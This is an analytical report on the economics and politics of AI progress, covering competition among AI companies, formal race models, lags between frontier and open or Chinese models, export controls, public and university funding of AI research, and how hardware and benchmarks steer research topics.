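A company may build data centers ahead of its sales because a competitor is building them too. Such rivalry can speed up AI development, but it can also make research less efficient and less profitable. Economists have found both effects outside AI. Classic models of patent races predict that rivalry speeds up innovation, while later work found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026).

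### How competition speeds research up and slows it down

An AI company has to keep paying for research, because if it stopped improving its models, it would soon be competing with free ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within about a year.

Fear of a rival can also lead a company to release a model earlier. Customers get the model sooner and it starts earning money sooner, but the company has already trained it, so an early release speeds up progress only if the company finishes its next model sooner too. The release also lets competitors train on the model's answers sooner.

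Companies also compete for the same researchers. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) already described competition for a limited pool of talent. In 2026, Epoch AI put the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for purchasing power, the American salaries are about twice as high. A researcher who changes employers doesn't add to the field's total staff, but brings ideas from the old job and may get more done at a company with more chips.

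Competition slows research when companies hide their methods and others spend staff time and chips rediscovering them. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months, each repeating work OpenAI had already done. OpenAI had only those months to profit from being first. If copying became much easier, companies might prefer to wait for another company to pay for the next discovery.

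### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

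A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

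(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 0.595 and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut too. The cuts stop when both teams reach s = 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 by one team would lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has halved and the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50 percent.

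The table gives the risk for other values, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | What teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Their own capability | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Everyone's capability | 42% |

More teams and more enmity (e) raise the risk, while a larger μ lowers it because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, more information also raises the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. Benchmarks make capability fairly public in today's industry.

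The model's most important assumption for the pace of AI is that capability is fixed. A team can move faster only by skimping on safety, so the model explains why rivals might cut corners but not why they would buy more chips. The model also doesn't represent time, and it gives second place no commercial reward, although several AI companies earn billions of dollars at the same time.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race over time among three companies, each of which chooses how much of its compute to devote to making models more capable. The first to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three have at stake. In the baseline, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.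 If they all followed a rule that maximized their joint payoff, it would take 69 months.

The 51-month difference is not an estimate of how much time rivalry saves, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the racing companies would take 18 months. Gan took that figure from a published scenario, together with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. By the model's formula, a company that takes 69 months puts only about 0.06 percent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 percent in the race. Such a near halt makes sense only if the danger is very large.

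Gan finds that if every company published its results immediately, rivals could copy them, so no company could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late or not at all, so a lead of a few months may still be worth racing for.

Experiments can at least test whether people behave as race models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers, who repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more. Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor a player's taste for risk made a significant difference.

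In further analysis of the data from 338 players, the researchers found that people were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so. Players who fell behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These findings are weak evidence about companies because they come from volunteers in a short game and were discovered after the main predictions had failed.

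### How long a lead lasts

A lead among the top American companies can last only days or weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, February 5, 2026. Epoch AI scored them at 155.9 and 155.3 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. All three scores are well within one another's margins of error.

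Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take longer to catch up, as do Chinese models, many of which are also open-weight. The main estimates come from Epoch AI (including its page *Open-weight models*), the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026).

| Models compared with the frontier | Test | Lag |
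|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight | Public benchmarks (forum post) | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight | Private benchmarks (forum post) | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
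| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 months |

The lag is longer on private tests, probably because developers can tune a model to public ones, so the longer estimates deserve more trust. Even on Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag corresponds to an 8-point gap, which is more than six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

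Reports that the United States has lost its AI lead over China usually rely on a few tests. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in one text ranking and cost 40 percent less. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly worse than the best recent models on cyber tasks.

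A six-month lead can still be valuable. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many customers pay for them even as open models take over older tasks at a much lower price. Axios warned that Kimi K3 weakened the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Yet Anthropic raised a record sum four months later, so easy copying has not visibly discouraged investment in the leading companies.

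### Keeping up with less computing power

Companies that trail the leaders can stay close to them on much smaller budgets. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million, according to CAISI, but its GLM-5.2 of June 2026 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall. About six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of it with perhaps a tenth of the training compute.

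Epoch AI considers three explanations. Followers may invent better methods, but leaders also have good researchers, and they have more chips for testing ideas. Followers may also copy published or leaked ideas. For example, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their weights.

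Distillation helps followers more than leaders, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also takes little text, with about 4 billion tokens being enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. A model with 7 billion weights distilled from R1 scored 92.8 percent on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3. On graduate-level science questions, it scored only 49.1 percent, compared with R1's 71.5.

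Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for some, but not all, of a tenfold gap in compute. Followers still need their own reinforcement learning, and leaders can keep their strongest models private. A follower that depends on distillation also can't set the pace of development.

### Government programs and military demand

Companies compete for customers, while governments also want military strength and control over technology their economies depend on. Governments can change the pace of AI development by paying for AI, easing rules at home or denying a rival the inputs it needs to build AI.

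In the United States, most of the money is private. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is meant to help companies build faster by removing regulations, speeding up infrastructure approval and having agencies, especially the Department of Defense, buy more AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone much further in 2024, recommending a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. Epoch AI estimated that a national project on that scale could pay for a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

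Military demand for AI has been modest compared with company spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI alone spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Much of the military money reaches frontier research only indirectly, if at all, because two of the best-known contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, don't build frontier models.

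In 2017, China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The state-owned Bank of China has since announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (almost $150 billion), according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). But the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but commits the country only to exploring its "development paths". A state project to build AGI would need to pool the country's computing power, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do so.

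### Whether chip controls slowed China

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Many of its officials came to believe that whichever country built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. Several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near and would rather have the world, including China, depend on American chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees with them, while Anthropic wants tighter controls. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge observed in July that the Trump administration had repeatedly reversed itself on trade restrictions.

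China has much less computing power than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset and China 15 percent, although the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the global total. Export controls on chips contribute to the gap, as do China's weaker domestic chip production and smaller budgets. Chinese companies get around some of the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud.

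The effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the capability gap between American and Chinese models had changed little, though the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and could widen as American companies opened much larger data centers. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may already be widening. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

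A steady lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. If Chinese developers distill American models, they can stay about seven months behind even when a chip shortage badly damages their own research. The controls also began a month before ChatGPT came out, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare with. The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies somewhat, since those companies would surely have bought more chips without them, but nobody can say by how many months.

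Slowing China's AI development may have little effect on how fast the frontier advances. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 was American, so slowing China would slow the frontier only if it reduced the pressure on American companies.

### The case against the race story

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could itself do harm, for instance by encouraging developers to cut corners. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began largely as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

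An article in Transformer, based on joint work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how companies have used the story of an AI race with China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the US government to sacrifice regulation at home.

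*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. On this view, the stakes are high enough to justify racing even if China's intentions are unclear. Supporters can also point out that the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and that Chinese models are only months behind.

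The critics are right that many people who promote the race story profit from it, but that doesn't make the story false. Their better evidence is China's policy, which so far looks more like an industrial plan than a sprint to AGI. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. Even a mistaken belief in a race can speed up development if it brings companies more money and fewer rules. The critics' argument also does not cast doubt on the rivalry among American companies.

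### The missing comparison

The net effect of rivalry on the pace of AI progress has not been measured, because nobody has observed the industry with the same chips, money and researchers but without rivalry. Short leads and high salaries show that competition is intense, but not whether the extra spending it causes outweighs the duplicated work and lost rewards.

An agreement to go slower would provide something like an experiment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not how fast companies develop their models, so it doesn't provide one. Under Gan's model, the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

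## Universities and public funding

Universities, often using public money, train the researchers AI companies compete to hire. They also supply early ideas, openly published results and outsiders who can check companies' claims about their models. Research grants pay for much of this. A professor who wins a grant typically spends a large part of it on doctoral students and equipment. The students run experiments, publish what they find and then take jobs, many at companies. One grant can therefore lead to both a new method and several people who know how to use it.

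Companies have less reason to pay for research that may take decades to make money, because competitors can use a general method as soon as it is public. In ScienceNet's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla cites the transformer as a cautionary example. Google patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google to use it.

### Three methods that reached commercial models

Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backward from a network's output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known version in 1986, while working at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon University. They thanked the US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation for funding. Apart from narrow uses such as reading handwritten checks, the method had little commercial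 success until AlexNet, 26 years later.

Attention moved into commercial use much faster. It lets a network weight the words of a passage by their relevance to the word it is producing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for translation in 2014, working mainly at the University of Montreal with Canadian public grants and publicly funded computers. Google was using attention in its translation service by 2016. In 2017, Google researchers built the transformer by keeping attention and dropping the word-by-word network that the Montreal team had combined it with.

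The third method, used in reinforcement learning, limits how much each training step can change a model's behavior, because one bad step can ruin it. John Schulman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the method in 2015. Their funders included the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. Schulman helped found OpenAI at the end of that year and developed a simpler version there, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT in 2022.

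These cases show that public money can lead to commercial AI, but they are all successes, so they can't be used to estimate how many grants produced nothing useful. They also don't prove that companies would have missed the ideas without public funding. Paul Werbos, for example, had described backpropagation for neural networks in a 1974 Harvard thesis, so the method probably didn't depend on any one grant.

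*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) credits universities with backpropagation and the first advances in deep learning, and companies with the transformer, the GPT models and ResNet, the Microsoft network that popularized residual connections. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that academics invented nearly all of AI's core technologies.

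### The shift to companies

Universities released more notable machine learning models than companies did every year until 2014. In 2025, Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 87 notable models from companies (91.6 percent of the total), five from collaborations between companies and universities, and one from a university alone. Epoch AI selects these models by hand for their performance, citations or historical importance, so the count does not measure who does the most research.

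Large models show the same shift. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and called a model large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* summarizes figures on people and benchmarks that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in 2023. The table adds an estimate of who owns the computers.

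| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic labs' share of large models | About 65% (early 2010s) | About 10% (early 2020s) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Share of 20 benchmarks on which companies had the best model, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) | Brookings |
| Share of new AI doctorates going to industry | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) | Brookings |
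| Companies' share of AI supercomputer performance | 40% (2019) | 80% (2025) | Pilz and colleagues |

Money explains much of the shift. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. The National AI Research Resource, a US program to give academics computing power and data, had a planned budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every nine days. In the same week in 2024, Princeton University announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000.

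Even with enough chips, a university would struggle to train a frontier model. Large clusters need dedicated engineers to spread the work across chips and deal with hardware failures, while doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. The largest language-style model that Besiroglu and colleagues found from an academic-led team was a protein model. It ran on a US government supercomputer and used less than 1 percent as much compute as industry's largest model.

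Universities still publish most AI research, with 68.1 percent of publications in 2024 compared with 11.5 percent from companies, according to Stanford HAI. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, even as their share of notable models grew. They may be publishing less of their best work, although the 2024 ranking will change as citations accumulate.

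### The supply of researchers

Professors, as well as new graduates, are leaving universities for companies. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who counted 211 AI faculty leaving North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. That is only about 14 a year, but most came from the top departments, which train the most influential students.

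Universities' losses to industry are probably greatest among the most promising researchers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers. The study used a model to estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with average citations who were ten years into theirs. According to Stanford HAI, American computer science professors earn an average of $113,000, compared with $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta.

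Researchers who leave universities may be more productive at first because they have access to more chips, but their departure can reduce the number of doctoral students trained in later years. If a professor who would have graduated one doctoral student a year leaves 20 years before retirement, the university will graduate 20 fewer students unless it finds a replacement.

The number of computing students may also be falling. Undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years, enrollment fell by 18 percent in undergraduate programs and 27 percent in graduate programs. The decline doesn't yet mean that AI laboratories will run short of researchers. Most American graduate students in computing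 are studying for master's degrees, and many AI researchers trained in mathematics or physics. A student who skips a computing degree in 2026 would not have finished a doctorate until the mid-2030s.

Migration could matter sooner. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. American universities and companies both recruit from this group. Researchers who stay abroad can still contribute to AI progress, so the United States loses more than the field does.

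### Access to chips and publication

Academics can do a lot of research without training a frontier model. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (October 2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues examined papers from eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of the 34,828 accepted papers, 5,889 dealt with foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. They also included 613 rejected or withdrawn papers from one conference, ICLR, and surveyed 229 first authors.

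The study sorted papers by the senior author's employer. Universities produced 4,851, companies 1,425, and hospitals, independent researchers and others 239. (These add up to 6,515, slightly more than the accepted and rejected papers combined, while the study's stated total is 6,517.) The average per institution was similar, at 7.9 papers for universities and 8.7 for companies. Google and Microsoft had the most papers.

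The median accepted paper used four graphics chips, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Most papers didn't involve building a model from scratch. About 49 percent studied how trained models run, 36 percent studied post-training, and 13 percent studied pre-training. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. Much university research therefore depends on companies continuing to release model weights.

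Citations correlated modestly with the number of chips and more strongly with total processing power. At ICLR, accepted papers used more computing power on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Hao and colleagues conclude that computing power makes publication at top conferences more likely, but rejections from one conference are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Reputation may also bring well-known research groups both more chips and more citations.

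The data on chips are poor. Only about 17 percent of papers stated how many chips the work used. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the published number with the author's own report, and in 46 percent of those cases the published number was too low, partly because it left out some experiments.

Data on funding are just as sparse. About 1,000 papers named a type of funder, and around 85 percent of those named a government. This figure does not show how much foundation-model research governments fund, because academics usually have to acknowledge their grants, while company employees have no outside grant to mention.

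### Whether AI is using up old public ideas

One view is that companies are relying on ideas that universities published years ago. They hire the people who might have produced the next ideas, then publish less of what those people discover. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* warns that research is becoming less open, which weakens the foundation of scientific progress. On this view, AI can keep improving for years while the supply of new ideas shrinks.

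*Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint by Beichen Lu and colleagues on computer science research from 1990 to 2025. The preprint suggests that major AI breakthroughs can draw so much attention to the winning approach that ideas become less diverse. Popular AI notes that this is a hypothesis about research, not evidence that models are improving more slowly.

The worry about "using up" ideas is that researchers will run out of promising ways to extend old ideas before anyone finds new ones. Whether that happens depends on how many new ideas companies produce themselves. The phrase "using up" is a little misleading, because one company's use of backpropagation does not leave less of it for others.

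Others argue that companies now produce the more disruptive work. Liang and colleagues studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Papers published by company teams in 2015 were 74 percent more likely than academic papers to be among the most-cited tenth. Company papers also scored 42 percent higher on an index of disruption. In a separate set of notable models, company teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models in 2022 and academic teams two.

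The same study found that academic papers were more novel, meaning that they cited more unusual combinations of earlier work. On this measure, the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper in 2020. Teams with both academic and company researchers tended to resemble company teams, and their papers were cited often but were less novel.

This could be a useful division of labor, in which universities explore ideas and companies develop them. Brookings doubts that it will last, because basic AI research can go into products almost immediately, as the transformer did. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) examined language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022. It found that academic and company papers grew more alike, especially after major technical changes, and that universities became less dominant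 as a source of knowledge during those changes.

Companies can do basic research, so the strongest version of the first view is wrong. But most of the evidence for the second view comes from years when company laboratories published freely. The faster progress since 2024 doesn't settle the matter either, because the damage from a decline in university research could appear soon or not for decades. Backpropagation took 26 years to have a large commercial effect, and attention took two.

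### What citations measure

Citations are reasonably good evidence of which published papers other researchers read and build on. They are much weaker evidence of where a product came from. The disruption index illustrates the problem. Its usual form is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here, a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores high if later researchers cite it and stop citing what came before.

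Suppose a company paper builds on an idea from a university paper. Of 100 later papers, 60 cite only the company paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the university paper. The company paper's score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. If 50 of the 60 had also cited the university paper, the score would be (10 − 70)/100, or −0.6, even though the company's contribution would be the same. A high score may mean that the new work made the older work obsolete, or that later authors forgot to credit the older work.

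*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers cite more recent work and fewer old papers than unfunded research does. Counting their references would therefore tend to understate how much they rely on work from earlier decades. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not capture disruption or novelty in the ordinary sense, and that citations miss what company researchers learned at university. In Schulman's case, a citation can link the Berkeley method to OpenAI's version, but it can't show how much of the later work depended on what he had learned at Berkeley.

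Many companies have few citations to count. In a preprint covered by ScienceNet, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues searched for papers by 317 AI companies that had been privately valued at over $1 billion. More than half had never published a paper with an employee as first or corresponding author. OpenAI received almost 40 percent of all the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers. The study didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their work.

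### Dividing the credit

There is no accepted method for measuring how much of a current AI capability comes from earlier academic research. Even complete records would not solve this, because advances can depend on each other. Suppose attention and Google's redesign together cut training compute eightfold, but neither saves anything without the other. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each appears responsible for all of it, and their shares add up to 200 percent. Shapley values would give each half, but this is a convention for sharing credit and does not measure what each one caused.

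It might be better to ask how much later the capability would have arrived without the academic work. The grant saved only a year if another researcher would have found the same method a year later, but it may have saved decades if nobody else would have looked for it. Independent discoveries such as Werbos's suggest that the delay is sometimes short, but nobody can observe it directly.

Patents and licenses document some transfers of university research to companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) mentions PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, which came from graduate work at Stanford. The university patented it. Most AI methods reach companies through papers and new employees, without a license that would show who used them.

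Secrecy makes these paths harder to follow. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so outsiders often can't tell which published methods a model uses, let alone remove one to measure its effect. Independent evaluators may get closer access, but Anthropic and OpenAI, citing concerns about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what those evaluators can publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

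## How funding, hardware and benchmarks steer research topics

Money and chips influence what AI researchers study as well as how quickly they get results. Funders choose among projects, chips run some algorithms far faster than others, and benchmarks reward whatever their scoring rules measure. A field that puts nearly all its resources into one approach can move fast while that approach works, but it has few developed alternatives if the approach stops working.

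### Company money in published research

Authors usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* uses these acknowledgments to identify company funding. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and uses data from a longer period to show the trend. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2 percent around 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The fall may only mean that companies publish more of their work on their own websites.

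| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index divided by papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public body or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

An h5-index of 570 means that 570 of the group's papers from the five years have at least 570 citations each. The ratio in the last column, which the study presents as the share of highly cited papers, falls as a group grows. If a group doubled in size with the same mix of papers, its h5-index would less than double, because each paper would need more citations to count. The medians don't have this problem, and they are still about twice as high for company-funded papers as for publicly funded ones.

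However, funding type explains very little of the difference in citations between individual papers. The study gives a correlation of 0.133 between the two and incorrectly reports this as 13.3 percent of the variance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is under 2 percent. Some of the companies' lead in citations also comes from papers that introduce tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, which researchers cite because they used the software.

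Company-funded papers give other company-funded work a share of their citations that is 2 percentage points above the average across company-funded papers, publicly funded papers and papers without a funder. The study calls this insular, but the other two groups favor their own work even more. Company-funded papers also direct 77 percent of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75 percent for publicly funded papers and 72 percent for papers without a funder. The study seems to have picked the ten fields that company-funded papers cite most, which would inflate even this small difference.

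### Research on systems already in use

Companies may have a larger effect on the topics that few people study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A search of these papers found that only 4 percent of those from companies and 6 percent of those from universities dealt with high-risk uses or effects of AI products, such as medical advice, misinformation, persuasion and copyright violations. With joint papers divided among the institutions involved, the companies had nine papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation, while the universities had 53 on each.

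Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company has good reason to keep its records private if they show that its product misleads people, especially when customers are suing. They also point to company researchers' interest in catastrophic risks, which draws attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. However, the companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability in general, compared with 12 percent at the universities.

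Incentives are a less likely reason for the universities' own low share, since universities have no product to protect. They probably lack the data, because companies hold the records of what users ask and what goes wrong. If so, companies influence academic research even without funding it. The counts are rough because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. Companies may also study these risks without publishing the results.

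### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" in a paper of the same name. A research idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are the best-known example of hardware steering research. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and running it takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor (CPU) of the 1990s did them more or less in sequence and had to keep fetching numbers from memory. Engineers designed graphics processors (GPUs) to calculate many parts of a video game's picture at once, so they can also do thousands of a network's multiplications at the same time.

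Researchers began training networks on GPUs in the 2000s, decades after the invention of backpropagation. GPUs greatly reduced the hardware needed. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Before that, most AI researchers had worked on symbolic methods, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules. Hooker argues that these methods stayed popular partly because they suited the computers and programming languages of the time, especially LISP and Prolog.

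The transformer suits GPUs better than the LSTM did, because it can process all the tokens in a training passage at once. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that such a good fit attracts investment and better tools, until a design's dominance looks inevitable. But hardware can't be the whole explanation. The transformer also needed far fewer FLOP than the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, and a FLOP count doesn't depend on how fast a chip runs. Part of that gap may come from researchers' greater experience with transformers, which could itself be a result of the transformer's fit with GPUs.

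Chipmakers tend to reinforce the methods that already dominate. When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and the investment made sense only if the chip would stay in use for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore preferred methods that already had paying users. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are optimized for large matrix multiplications. Nobody knows how good capsule networks would have become on chips built for them, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are very hard to answer.

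The hardware lottery can also speed up progress. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that it concentrates effort on ideas researchers can use immediately, as happened with deep learning after AlexNet. Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them.

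### Benchmarks and the single score

Benchmarks became central to AI because DARPA, an American funding agency, wanted to know what it was getting for its money. Until the 1980s, it gave a few elite groups large grants with hardly any conditions. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remember this as "patient money". According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history based on 45 interviews and 90,000 papers, DARPA turned to benchmarks when the results disappointed it.

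In 1985, DARPA program manager Allen Sears proposed a speech recognition contest. The agency would score every system on recordings its builders had never seen, give the grant to the winner and require all the teams to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The statistical system won decisively the next year against a larger group. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", so this early benchmark widened the range of methods in the field by testing an unfashionable one fairly.

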